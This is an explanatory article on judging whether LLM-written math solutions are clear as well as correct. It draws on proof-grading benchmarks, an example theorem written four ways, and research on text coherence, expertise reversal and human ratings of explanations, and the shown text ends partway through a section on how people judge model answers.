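# Judging Whether a Model's Explanation Is Clear as Well as Correct

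## The difference between a correct solution and a clear one

Large language models (LLMs) now write solutions to difficult mathematical problems, and many of those solutions are correct. But a correct solution can still be hard to follow if it skips steps, uses terms the reader doesn't know, or buries a short idea in routine algebra. A text's explanatory quality is how well it lets a particular reader follow an argument, check it and use it again. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that benchmarks for proof writing have measured almost only correctness.

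Scoring often starts from a reference solution, a correct solution that an expert wrote or approved as the standard for judging others. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print one for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns a polynomial with no repeated roots and asks for a proof that at least one root is not a real number. The reference solution begins by reducing the problem to its smallest case and spends half a sentence on why this is allowed, which is enough for a contestant at that level but not for many other readers. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected more than 5,000 model-written proofs for people to grade, and they warned the LLM that assisted their graders that official solutions "are often overly succinct".

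### How graders decide that a solution is correct

The method that takes the least work is to compare final answers. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) gives a small language model the problem, the answer key and the candidate's answer, and the model accepts any answer equivalent to the key. The grade depends only on the final answer, however good or bad the argument is.

Right answers with bad arguments are common. Dekoninck and colleagues took model solutions that reached the correct final answer to contest problems, and had people check the reasoning. Insisting on a valid proof cost Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 8% of its final-answer accuracy and cost OpenAI's o3 almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. (Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.)

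Many problems, such as proofs, have no final answer to compare, so someone has to read the argument and mark it, often using a scheme that divides the reference solution into steps. Ma and colleagues' scheme for the polynomial problem has seven points: one for the reduction to the smallest case, two for a counting argument, two for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients vanish, and two for proving that this cannot happen when the roots are all real and distinct. A solution that doesn't justify the reduction can score at most six, but none of the points depend on whether a reader could learn the argument from the text.

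Dekoninck and colleagues used a simpler scale, correct or incorrect. Their 13 judges, all former competitors at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, passed a proof if it would earn at least five points out of seven. A proof could still pass if it skipped a step that needed little reasoning, but it failed if it called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious. The models were told they would be graded on "accuracy, thoroughness, and clarity", but the judges' labels recorded only correctness.

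Expert grading is slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares texts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives the problem and a candidate solution, sometimes with the reference solution and marking scheme, and must find the errors and assign a grade. The judge's prompt sets the grading criteria, and none of the three prompts described here specifies who the solution is for. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) defines a correct solution as one that is logically sound and reaches the right final answer. A stricter prompt in the same paper begins "Do not fill in gaps yourself." A prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) treats the reference solution as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", so a different valid approach can also earn full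 marks.

The best model judges do well at deciding whether a proof is correct. In a test by Dekoninck and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of the proofs, while two human judges agreed with each other on 90.4%. Grading subtle faults on a seven-point scale is harder. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in reference solutions and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

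Under the undergraduate marking criteria in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), clarity and conciseness are important, but correctness and rigour are the primary factors. The descriptions of the individual marks are about errors, gaps and missing justification.

Graders of proofs normally read the solution text, which is the finished write-up a model gives its reader. Many models first produce a reasoning trace, in which they try and abandon approaches, and special markers usually separate the trace from the write-up. The two can differ greatly. A long, disorganized trace may precede a tidy proof, or a model may work out a full argument in the trace and then write a summary that omits half the steps.

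### Four questions about the same text

When people call a solution "good", they tend to conflate four questions: whether the answer is right, whether the argument is valid, whether all the needed steps are present, and whether a specified reader can follow them.

o3's lucky answers have one of the first two without the other. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates validity from completeness in its list of model errors. In an "invalid deduction", the conclusion does not follow from the premises the model cites. In an "insufficient premise" error, the model cites relevant premises but too few to reach the conclusion. Adding a missing line may fix the second error, but the first needs a different step.

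Even completeness depends on the reader, because one person may need a step that another finds unnecessary. A gap is a step, definition or fact that the text omits and the reader must supply. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) prepared two kinds of rubric for 272 university-level problems. The expert rubric permits implicit steps if a specialist would find them trivial, while the course rubric requires textbook definitions and step-by-step derivation. A proof that is complete under the expert rubric can therefore have many gaps under the course rubric.

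A reader may get lost even when a solution includes every step, because order, notation and length also matter. Researchers have tried to define measurable properties of clarity, including coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader needs), legibility (whether the reader can follow it, though studies define this differently) and checkability (whether a verifier accepts correct solutions and rejects convincing wrong ones).

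A fifth question is whether the text reports how the model really reached its answer. This concerns the model's workings rather than the reader's understanding, so a proof can be clear even if the model reached its answer some other way.

### One theorem written four ways

A theorem from a first course in abstract algebra shows the questions pulling apart: every finite integral domain is a field. Both terms name systems of numbers, or of things like numbers, that one can add, subtract and multiply. An expert might prove the theorem in one line, version A:

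> For nonzero a, the map x ↦ ax is injective, hence surjective, so some x gives ax = 1.

Mathematicians do write like this. When calvino asked an online forum *Why is every finite Integral Domain a field?*, one reply gave much the same chain in a single sentence. In another, which began "Counting!", the writer asked only how many nonzero multiples a nonzero element has and how many nonzero elements there are.

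A newcomer has to supply five things that version A omits:

- What an integral domain is. American Institute of Mathematics' *Section 16.2 Integral Domains and Fields*, part of an online algebra textbook, defines it as a commutative ring with identity that has no zero divisors. In plainer words, the usual rules of arithmetic hold (division aside), there is a 1, and two nonzero elements never multiply to zero. Arithmetic on a six-hour clock fails the test, because 2 × 3 comes back round to 0.
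- What a field is. It is a commutative ring with identity in which every nonzero a has an inverse, an x with ax = 1. The integers form an integral domain but not a field, since no integer x gives 2x = 1.
- Why the map is injective, which means that different x always give different ax.
- Why finiteness makes an injective map surjective, which means that every element of the system turns up as some ax. The word "finite" does not even appear in version A.
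- Why 1 in particular turns up, and why that finishes the proof.

The last gap can confuse a reader, even though it may look too small to mention. In *Finite Integral Domains .... Adkins & Weintraub, Propn 1.5*, Math Amateur had a textbook's short proof, including the surjectivity step, but could not see why it followed that ax = 1 has a solution. Another forum member explained it in two sentences. This is only one case, but Math Amateur is the kind of reader the textbook was written for.

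Authors differ over which gaps to close. The worked solution *finite integral domain is a field* spells out injectivity, then goes from finite to surjective in one clause. At the same step, yark (2013), in *a finite integral domain is a field*, names the pigeonhole principle (if n letters go into n pigeonholes and no two share, no hole stays empty). The American Institute of Mathematics text justifies injectivity only with "left cancellation", which is fair because the cancellation law and its proof appear just before the theorem. So what counts as a gap depends partly on what the reader has just read.

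Version B closes all five:

> Let R be a finite integral domain, that is, a finite commutative ring with 1 ≠ 0 in which two nonzero elements never have product 0. To show that R is a field, we need, for each nonzero a in R, some x in R with ax = 1. Fix a nonzero a and consider the map that sends each x in R to ax. This map sends different elements to different outputs, because if ax = ay, then a(x − y) = 0, and since a is not 0, x − y must be 0, so x = y. The map therefore has as many different outputs as R has elements. Since R is finite, these outputs are all of R. In particular, 1 is an output, so ax = 1 for some x in R.

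For example, on a five-hour clock, multiplying by a = 2 sends 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. No element repeats, so all five appear, and 1 appears at x = 3.

Version C has the same argument with more around it:

> Let R be a finite integral domain. Then R is a ring, so for all x, y and z in R we have (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) and x + y = y + x; there is a 0 with x + 0 = x; and each x has a negative −x with x + (−x) = 0. Also (xy)z = x(yz), xy = yx and x(y + z) = xy + xz, and there is a 1 with 1x = x. Moreover 1 ≠ 0, and two nonzero elements never have product 0. We want to show that R is a field. This means that for each nonzero a in R we want some x in R with ax = 1. Fix a nonzero a. Our goal is to find x with ax = 1. Consider the map that sends each x in R to ax. If ax = ay, then a(x − y) = 0, and since a is not 0, x − y must be 0, so x = y. Thus different elements go to different places.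 Recall that we are looking for x with ax = 1. The map has as many different outputs as R has elements, and R is finite, so these outputs are all of R. One of them is 1. Hence there is x with ax = 1, which is what we wanted to find. Since a was any nonzero element, R is a field.

Every statement in version C is true, but most readers don't need seven of its eight ring axioms, or three statements of the goal before the proof reaches it. The remaining axiom, distributivity, might help a beginner see why ax − ay equals a(x − y).

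Version D copies version B as far as "so x = y" and then continues:

> The map therefore pairs each element of R with its own output. Since every element of R takes part in the pairing, every element of R is an output. In particular, 1 is an output, so some x in R satisfies ax = 1.

This reads as smoothly as version B, but it isn't a valid proof, even though the theorem is true. The second sentence goes from "every element has an output" to "every element is an output" without justification, and the argument never uses finiteness. If it were valid, it would also apply to the integers and show, with a = 2, that 2 has an integer inverse. Doubling does send different integers to different integers, but the outputs are the even numbers, so 1 is not among them and 2 has no inverse.

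Version A doesn't mention finiteness either, but its "hence" is sound because R is finite in the theorem, and an expert can fill in the reason. Version D gives an incorrect reason.

### What a grader would make of them

A final-answer check can't be used here because the task states the conclusion in advance. A proof grader following the expert instructions of Gonzalez and colleagues gives full credit to any logically complete proof and allows gaps that a specialist would find trivial, so versions A, B and C all get full marks. A grader using the course rubric, or told not to fill in gaps, might deduct marks from version A for incompleteness but would still give B and C the same mark.

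Version D should fail, but a judge that assessed only fluency would have no reason to rank it below version B. Real LLM judges assess more than fluency, but they do tend to favor it. In *C2-Faith* (2026), when the judge model o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step, its reasoning often used phrases like "directly follows". The altered steps it missed had many procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", while those it caught more often contained concrete mathematical objects. The bad step in version D is nearly all words, so it is more like the steps o4-mini missed.

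*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports a similar result for factual questions rather than proofs. Inserting four true statements into a chain of reasoning broke its flow and made the judges more likely to reject the answer. Stray statements are a fault in themselves, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of fluency. Gonzalez and colleagues found that their strongest judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs that human experts had failed, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

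A judge that catches version D still has to choose among A, B and C, and the obvious rules favour different versions. If the reference solution is version A, rewarding closeness to it favours the brevity that suits an expert. Rewarding added detail may well put C first, because C closes every gap that B closes and has more detail besides. Version B is probably the best of the three for a student who knows what a ring is but has not seen this theorem, and neither rule selects it. To select it, a judge needs evidence about which omissions stop a given reader and which additions only slow that reader down.

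## What experts leave out and what readers need spelled out

Teachers judge whether an explanation is clear as well as correct whenever they hand out a worked solution. Most research on how they do this, and on what readers get from fuller or sparser texts, predates language models, and little of it uses proofs. But it does involve human readers, and several studies measured what those readers understood.

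### What physics instructors write, and what students do with it

*The Group Administered Interactive Questionnaire* (Yerushalmi, Henderson and colleagues, 2016) describes an exercise for 24 physics graduate students at the University of Pittsburgh who were training as teaching assistants. It uses one introductory mechanics problem. You whirl a stone on a string in a vertical circle of radius 65 cm and let go when the stone is moving straight up. The stone weighs 18 newtons and must rise 23 metres above the lowest point of the circle. How hard must you pull on the string as the stone passes that lowest point?

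Someone who knows mechanics can answer in two lines. Write W for the stone's weight, m for its mass, v for its speed at the bottom, h for the height, R for the radius and g for the acceleration due to gravity:

Conservation of energy gives mv²/2 = mgh, so v² = 2gh. Newton's second law gives F − W = mv²/R, so F = W(1 + 2h/R) ≈ 1,292 newtons.

Both lines are correct, but a beginner may ask why the first leaves out the hand's pull, which acts on the stone until release. The string pulls at right angles to the stone's motion, so it adds no energy. The beginner may also wonder why the speed at release never appears, or why the pull has to be about 70 times the stone's weight.

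The assistants first wrote a solution that they would give to students. They then compared three ready-made ones. The first, a "bare-bones" solution like those in textbook answer manuals, left many steps to the reader. The second gave more steps and put reasons beside the equations. The third opened with a plan, explained the choice of each principle, did the calculation separately and checked the answer at the end.

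Teaching assistants who noticed explanation in example solutions generally valued it. In *Teaching assistants' beliefs regarding example solutions in introductory physics*, Lin, Henderson and colleagues (2016) report that 11 of the 24 assistants noticed whether a solution explained its reasoning in words, and 10 valued this. Nine noticed an overview of the plan, and seven valued it. The assistants' own solutions explained much less. Of the 23 they handed in, three outlined the sub-problems and six justified any of the principles they used. None stated a goal for each sub-problem, and only one checked the final answer.

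The assistants did include the things a physicist writes down anyway, and every solution had a diagram. *TA-Designed vs. Research-Oriented Problem Solutions* (Lin, Singh and colleagues, 2016), a shorter report on the same group, reports that 18 solutions explicitly included conservation of energy and eight explicitly included Newton's second law. So most of the solutions used a law of motion without saying which one.

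The assistants gave several reasons for writing so little. Some worried that students "won't have patience" for a detailed solution. Five mentioned saving time, and the class discussion showed that they mostly meant their own. Two thought that a shorter solution left less room for mistakes. Others saw brevity as a standard that students should learn to meet, and one wrote that physics "should be solved in the most simple way". An assistant educated in China had only seen solutions with a few key steps, because students there were expected to do the thinking themselves.

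Expertise is probably one reason explanations leave things out. Lin and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 30% of physics graduate students regarded introductory problem solving as essentially "plug and chug", or putting numbers into a formula. Many of them could see at once which principle applied. Someone who immediately sees that a problem can be solved using energy may not remember that choosing the principle was a step.

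Some assistants also wanted solutions to be explained and brief, often without noticing that these aims conflicted. Fourteen commented on explanation and also on length or thoroughness. Nine of them wanted the reasoning but disliked long solutions or full derivations, and all but one of the nine gave little or no reasoning in their own solutions. After the group discussion, three assistants who had preferred concise solutions changed their minds, and one explained that "if it's too concise, people may be confused".

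When an expert's solution is used as the reference, its brevity is weak evidence that readers didn't need the missing steps. The expert may have been busy, followed a custom, or not recognized them as separate steps. But the study covers only what instructors believe and write. Nobody gave the three solutions to students to find out which taught them most.

Students don't necessarily learn from a full solution either. Griston and Wilcox (2025), in *Motivating reflection in problem solving*, looked at 12 university physics courses in which students could earn back marks by comparing their homework with the posted solutions and explaining their mistakes. Averaged over a semester, between 18% and 41% of a class did so in a given week. The median student did it less often than that, because a small group did it regularly and most rarely bothered. (A student who checked the solutions and found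 nothing to correct would not show up in these figures, though Griston and Wilcox doubt that there were many.)

Some students who compared their work with a worked-out solution drew the wrong lesson. One quantum mechanics problem depended on the symmetry of a two-particle wavefunction. A student wrote that the mistake was failing to normalize the wavefunction, which means scaling it so that the probabilities add up to 1, but the student's wavefunction was already normalized. The solution may have contained every step without showing this student which one mattered.

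### How leaving something out could help

Some readers may find a text with fewer gaps harder to learn from. The argument for this depends on a particular model of reading.

Kintsch and Rawson describe a model in which a reader turns a text into small units of meaning called propositions and connects those that refer to the same thing. Often the text doesn't state the connection. If one sentence mentions a stone and the next begins with "It", the reader has to infer what "it" refers to. Larger gaps need bridging inferences, in which the reader supplies a fact that joins two statements.

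Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, describe two representations that a reader can build from a text. The textbase is a network of the ideas stated explicitly in the text. The situation model combines those ideas with the reader's existing knowledge, which lets the reader reorganize and apply them. A student with only a textbase for the one-line proof about finite integral domains could repeat that injective implies surjective without knowing why the argument fails for the integers.

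The model predicts that a well-connected text will help anyone build a textbase. Building a situation model, however, takes effort. A reader who meets a gap and has the knowledge to fill it must recall that knowledge and connect it to the text, while a reader who finds everything spelled out may not make that effort. A reader who lacks the knowledge can't fill the gap.

McNamara, Kintsch, Songer and Kintsch (1996) tested this in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* In their first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, and did better with versions that had better overall organization and more explanation. The second, more important experiment used four versions that combined high or low local coherence (how easily neighbouring sentences connect) with high or low global coherence (how clearly the parts serve the overall topic). According to Long and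 colleagues, the researchers raised local coherence by replacing pronouns with nouns, linking new concepts to familiar ones and using the same word for the same thing. They raised global coherence by adding headings and sentences that tied paragraphs to the topic.

The researchers assessed what the students already knew about the subject, then gave them several kinds of test after the reading. Free recall and questions about stated facts mainly measured the textbase. To measure the situation model, the researchers used questions that required inferences, problems to solve, and a task in which students sorted key words from the text into groups.

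Students of all kinds recalled more from the coherent text. On measures of deeper understanding, readers who knew little still did better with the coherent version, but readers who knew more did better with the sparse one. Editing Research, a Brigham Young University site for editors, quotes the paper's conclusion that "overly explicit writing is not only annoying" but also keeps readers from thinking actively about the content.

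A similar idea appears in the physics literature, where Lin and colleagues summarize research on self-explanation. Students explain a worked example to themselves as they go, often filling in what the solution omits. Those who do this more tend to learn more from the example, but they may be better students to begin with, so the correlation alone doesn't show that omissions help.

The benefit in the 1996 experiment was to learning. A referee checking whether a proof is valid gains nothing from having to rebuild a missing step, except perhaps a better memory of it. So even if gaps help knowledgeable students learn, that is a poor reason to leave them in a solution that someone needs to check.

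### Results that don't fit

Long and colleagues judged the evidence for the advantage of sparse texts to be mixed. Looking only at measures of the situation model, they found three patterns across the 1996 paper and a companion study that McNamara and Kintsch published the same year. Sometimes coherence made no difference. In the companion study, knowledgeable readers sometimes did better with the sparse text, while the choice of text made no difference to the other readers. The full crossover, in which each group did better with a different version, came from the 1996 paper.

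The companion study, which used a history text about the Vietnam War, has drawn a more basic complaint. Kamalski, Lentz and Sanders (2006), in *Effects of Coherence Marking on the Comprehension and Appraisal of Discourse*, point out that parts of the sparse version were impossible to understand without prior knowledge. It used the abbreviation ARVN for the South Vietnamese army, which only the fuller version explained, and required readers to know that Hanoi was in North Vietnam. Readers who didn't know these things could not have worked them out by trying harder. The fuller version also had extra examples and a different order, so it is hard to tell which change produced the result.

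Kamalski and colleagues therefore wrote texts that an outsider could follow in either version. The fuller versions had 25 more markers of coherence, such as headings, repeated nouns and phrases like "this is caused by". The topics were organ donation and genetic manipulation, each in an informative and a persuasive form, and the readers were 54 biology students and 26 history students. Four open questions tested understanding, with answers scored from 1 (wrong) to 3 (right). The average scores were:

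| Text and readers | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| Informative, history students | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Informative, biology students | 2.44 | 2.29 |
| Persuasive, history students | 1.46 | 1.92 |
| Persuasive, biology students | 2.22 | 2.39 |

On the informative texts, the markers helped the history students and made no significant difference to the biology students. Kamalski and colleagues call this a replication of the earlier result, but that overstates the match, since the biology students, who knew more about the subject, didn't do reliably better without the markers. On the persuasive texts, both groups tended to gain from the markers. The questions were also a poor measure. Their internal reliability was 0.33 for one topic and 0.45 for the other, where 1 would mean that all the questions measured the same thing.

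A second experiment replaced the questions with a more reliable sorting task and tested 67 medical students and 64 law or history students. Scores on a ten-point scale rose from 6.04 to 6.49 for informative texts and from 6.03 to 6.70 for persuasive ones. The gain was small and borderline statistically significant, and it did not depend on prior knowledge. The better test may have removed a false result, but Kamalski and colleagues leave open the possibility that the medical students didn't know quite the same things as the biology students.

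McNamara's group later found a limit to the advantage of sparse texts. SOLET Lab's *Cohesion publications* lists a 2007 paper by O'Reilly and McNamara whose title includes the claim that "good texts can be better for strategic, high-knowledge readers". If so, knowing the subject isn't enough to predict who benefits from gaps in a text, because how a person reads also matters.

### Connecting words, definitions and reasons

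These experiments changed different things in the name of coherence, and the differences matter for a solution. The easiest change is to add a connecting word. Writing "therefore" between two statements signals that the second is supposed to follow from the first, but doesn't explain why. In a study of fourth-graders, McNamara concluded that adding such cues without explanatory information was unlikely to be enough to help young readers with difficult texts. The same is probably true of an adult reading an unfamiliar proof, since a "hence" can only help a reader who already has the reason or can find it.

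Definitions and background facts fill a different kind of gap, and adding them can take few words. Long and colleagues took summaries of 12 episodes of *Star Trek* and prepared a version of each for people who didn't know the series. They gave characters their full names and roles, mentioned relevant relationships and defined terms such as "warp drive". The average length rose from 350 words to 384, or about 10%.

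Students who varied in their knowledge of the series then read one version or the other and tried to recognize sentences from it. Long and colleagues separated recollection, a vivid memory of having read the sentence, from a sense of familiarity, and expected recollection to reflect the situation model. Knowledge and coherence interacted in their effect on recollection but not on familiarity, so the right amount of background again seems to depend on the reader and the kind of understanding. These were stories, however, and even the sparse version was fairly easy to follow. A reader can still enjoy the plot after missing a character's job title, but a step in a proof that the reader can't justify leaves everything after it in doubt.

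The placement of an explanation may matter too. Several of the Pittsburgh assistants thought that students would skip the text block at the start of the third physics solution and go straight to the equations. They expected students to pay more attention to reasons placed beside the equations. This was only their guess, but Lin and colleagues also cite experiments in which marking off the subgoals of a worked example, which adds very few words, made students more likely to apply the method correctly in a new context.

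### The expertise reversal effect

Educational psychologists have studied the same pattern with many kinds of teaching besides text. In the expertise reversal effect, guidance that helps novices can fail to help, or can hinder, people who already know the subject. The usual explanation involves working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, guidance keeps novices from overloading this store. One reason it can hinder advanced learners, according to Lin and colleagues, is that redundant explanation is hard to ignore, so it takes up room they could use for something else.

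*A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge scored about half a standard deviation higher (d = 0.505) with high support than with low support. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support would score higher than about 69% of novices with low support. Learners with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with less support.

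This is stronger evidence for a reversal than the reading experiments provide, but "support" here covers more than the wording of a text, so the number doesn't measure how much closing a gap in the text helps. A writer would most like to know whether explaining too little to a novice is a worse mistake than explaining too much to an expert. Kamalski and colleagues' results for informative texts give a small hint. Adding markers raised the history students' average by 0.55 points and lowered the biology students' by 0.15, a drop that could easily be chance. On those figures, a writer who doesn't know the audience should explain more rather than less.

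Worked examples are a good case of support that novices need. In mathematics their average benefit is g = 0.48, or roughly half a standard deviation (g is nearly the same measure as d). That average is of little help in deciding how much detail each solution should include, but Lin and colleagues describe research that bears on this. Early in learning a skill, students do well with solutions that give the rationale for each step. Later, solutions without the rationale become more suitable, since students can supply it themselves.

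### Five small gaps

Omissions add up, even when each is harmless by itself. As a made-up example, suppose a proof has five gaps and a reader fills each one independently with probability p. The reader then follows the whole proof with probability p⁵. Readers with p = 0.9 and p = 0.99 would both call any single step easy, but the first would follow the whole proof about 59% of the time and the second about 95%.

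An expert checking a draft is likely to be the second reader and may find nothing wrong with it. If the author fills two of the five gaps, the first reader's chance rises from 59% to 73%, while the expert's rises only from 95% to 97%. So an expert's own reading of the proof is a poor guide to how much the extra sentences help the first reader.

Real gaps are not independent. In the extreme case, where all five depend on the same fact, a reader fills either all of them or none, and the first reader's chance of filling all five is 90% rather than 59%. Gaps also differ in difficulty, readers can stop to look things up, and some will fill a gap wrongly without noticing. The formula doesn't penalize extra text, so a proof that closes the same gaps in three times the space gets the same score. It also leaves out what a knowledgeable student learns from filling a gap unaided.

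### Letting the reader open a step

All these studies gave each reader a fixed text. The 2026 Explorable Proofs experiment instead let readers choose which steps of a proof to open. An expert can leave the steps closed and read a short proof, while a beginner can open the ones they find difficult. In principle this removes the worst of the conflict, because the details a beginner needs don't have to slow an expert down.

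When readers can expand the steps of an explanation, the author still has to decide which steps will open, what the closed version shows and how much the opened text assumes. If opening a step reveals a sentence with two more undefined terms, the beginner is no better off. Expandable steps also don't help with a gap the author never noticed, because the author won't have written anything to fill it.

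The format also requires readers to know when they are lost. Kamalski and colleagues asked people how well they had understood each text and compared the answers with their test scores. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.26 in the first experiment, and 0.86 and 0.49 in the second. Readers therefore have some sense of their own understanding, but in the first experiment it only weakly predicted their scores. The quantum mechanics student who blamed normalization would probably have opened the wrong step. Others may open nothing. In the courses that Griston and Wilcox studied, most students in a typical week didn't correct their work against the solutions, even though they could earn marks for doing so. A cautious design would start with the steps open for newcomers and let them close what they don't need.

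## How people rate model-written explanations

The simplest way to find out whether an explanation is clear is to ask people who read it, usually with a rating scale. Ratings cost little to collect and can come from the explanation's intended readers. But readers can only report the trouble they notice, and the readers Kamalski and colleagues studied were sometimes poor judges of how much they had understood.

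### Correct answers and helpful answers

In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to work on undergraduate theorems with a chatbot. The volunteers ranged from students to professors, and they didn't know which of three OpenAI models they were using. They gave each reply two scores from 0 to 6, one for mathematical correctness and one for how much it would help someone solve the problem. Volunteers who already knew the solution had to imagine an undergraduate seeing the problem for the first time.

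Over 261 interactions, the correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Correctness therefore accounts for about 69% of the variation in helpfulness (0.83 squared). The true link may be weaker, because the same person gave both scores and may have rated a reply higher on both if it made a good impression.

Some replies got full marks for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, which on this scale means unlikely to help or hurt. One cause was long-windedness. Collins and colleagues give the example of a volunteer who asked how to find a particular polynomial. GPT-4 replied with four general steps for finding any polynomial, starting with its degree. Other replies scored higher for helpfulness than for correctness. One from GPT-4 got 2 for correctness, meaning several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined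 a correct proof and named the theorem that the proof needed.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a co-author, noticed that GPT-4 often added text that explained nothing. For example, to show that a certain matrix squares to zero, it wrote the matrix twice, side by side, followed by the zero matrix. The line looks like a calculation but leaves out the multiplication, so a reader who doubted the result would still have to work it out.

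Helpfulness also depends on what the reader wants. One volunteer asked for hints, got poor ones, and found a step-by-step solution more helpful. The volunteer also pointed out that a full solution leaves a student with nothing to think through.

The correctness scores had a different weakness, which was that the volunteers who most needed an explanation had the most trouble telling whether it was right. Before each problem, the volunteers said how confident they were of solving it alone. Some who had little confidence then gave a wrong reply 6 out of 6 for correctness. In one of these replies, the model had misstated the degree of a polynomial. Volunteers said afterwards that long replies were hard to check, and one admitted to being "often too lazy" to do it.

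*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has a similar result for explanations of how a neural network behaves. Beginners gave the explanations an average of 4.29 out of 5 for factual correctness, while experts gave them 3.63. Beginners also rated them easier to understand, at 4.08 compared with 3.75. The experts were probably applying a stricter standard or noticing problems that the beginners missed, since knowing the subject is unlikely to make a text harder to follow.

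### Explanations written for different readers

Some researchers ask whether a text suits a particular audience. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write three answers to each "why" question, such as why leaves change color in the fall: one for people whose education ended at elementary school, one for high school graduates, and one for people with graduate training. They tested the answers in two studies.

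In one study, online crowdworkers acted as educators. They saw a question and an answer, but not the intended educational level, and chose the level that the answer suited. Each answer to the 400 questions received three ratings, and the majority determined its level. GPT-4's answers matched their intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Raters placed most answers at the high-school level.

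Explanations gathered from the web matched their intended level 79% of the time, but the comparison with GPT-4 is not entirely fair. It covered only 40 questions, and the paper's own authors gathered the texts. They looked for simple answers on a forum, high-school answers on blogs and general web pages, and graduate answers in research papers, then discussed which to keep. They could reject a text at the wrong level, while GPT-4 had one attempt. The result shows that texts at the right level were available, but it doesn't show that people asked to write an explanation would do better than GPT-4.

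In the other study, adults at each of the three education levels rated the answers as learners. The graduates had studied either physics or psychology. Five people from each background rated answers to each of the 40 questions. Each participant first saw an answer written for a randomly chosen level and said whether it introduced a new concept. If it didn't, they got a harder answer. If it did, they said whether the concept connected with anything familiar, and got an easier answer if it didn't. An answer counted as informative only if it introduced a new concept that connected with something the participant already knew.

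By this measure, GPT-4's answers were about 20% less informative than the web texts. The result was worst among physics graduates, who found GPT-4's graduate-level answer informative for only 19% of the questions, even though the researchers had picked answers that the "educators" placed at the right level. But an answer counts as informative only if it teaches the reader something new. A physicist who already knows why the sky is blue will learn no new concept from even a perfectly clear explanation, so the 19% may reflect what physicists already know as much as how GPT-4 writes.

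The GPT-4 version in these studies dates from June 2023, and newer models may adapt better. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, on plain-language summaries of medical research. Without information about the reader, the model's summaries supplied 33% of the extra help that readers had asked for, such as definitions or background. With a profile of the reader, they supplied 55%. The profile hardly improved the reading level, which missed the reader's by an average of 4.0 school grades without the profile and 3.6 with it. The share of added explanations that the researchers' automatic check could confirm from medical literature also fell, from 64% without the profile to 51% with it.

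Adapting a text may matter most for beginners. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compared machine-written summaries at three levels of complexity. Readers who knew least about a topic rated the simplest summaries much higher than the most complex ones, both for reading ease and for their own understanding. Readers who knew the topic well showed no significant difference, so these ratings give no evidence that simpler summaries harm knowledgeable readers, a possibility raised by the expertise reversal effect.

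### What readability formulas count

Joshi and colleagues also scored the explanations with readability formulas, which estimate how hard a text is from features that a computer can count. A common one is the Flesch reading ease score:

> score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

GPT-4's answers had average readability scores of 53.8 for elementary readers, 45.5 for high-school readers and 34.7 for graduates, where a higher score means an easier text. The averages are in the right order, but 53.8 is usually taken to mean high-school difficulty, which is too hard for elementary readers. Scores also varied so much within each level that the three groups overlapped heavily, mostly between high-school and college difficulty.

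GPT-4's graduate answers scored lower than its elementary ones almost entirely because they used longer words. The score fell by 19.1 points, and only 1.6 of those came from longer sentences, which grew from an average of 18.4 words to 20.0. Word length is a poor guide to what a reader needs to know. An answer could use short words throughout and never say why blue light scatters more than red. The formula would also give similar scores to versions B and D of the proof about finite integral domains, because they share most of their sentences, even though version D is invalid.

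Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which researchers on plain-language summaries use most, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings. The best formula had a correlation of 0.37, and five language models asked to judge reading ease had correlations between 0.45 and 0.56.

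People rated a summary about acute respiratory distress syndrome 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but most of the readability formulas put it at college level or harder. The formulas penalize the long medical name and don't account for the definition that follows it, "a very serious lung disease". A writer could improve the score by removing the name, even if the reader was a patient who needed to know it.

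The ratings in this comparison are readers' impressions. They show that the formulas' scores don't match what readers find easy to read, but they don't show whether readers understood the summaries.

### Longer explanations and more confident readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answer from its explanation. The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they computed from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants could not see those numbers.

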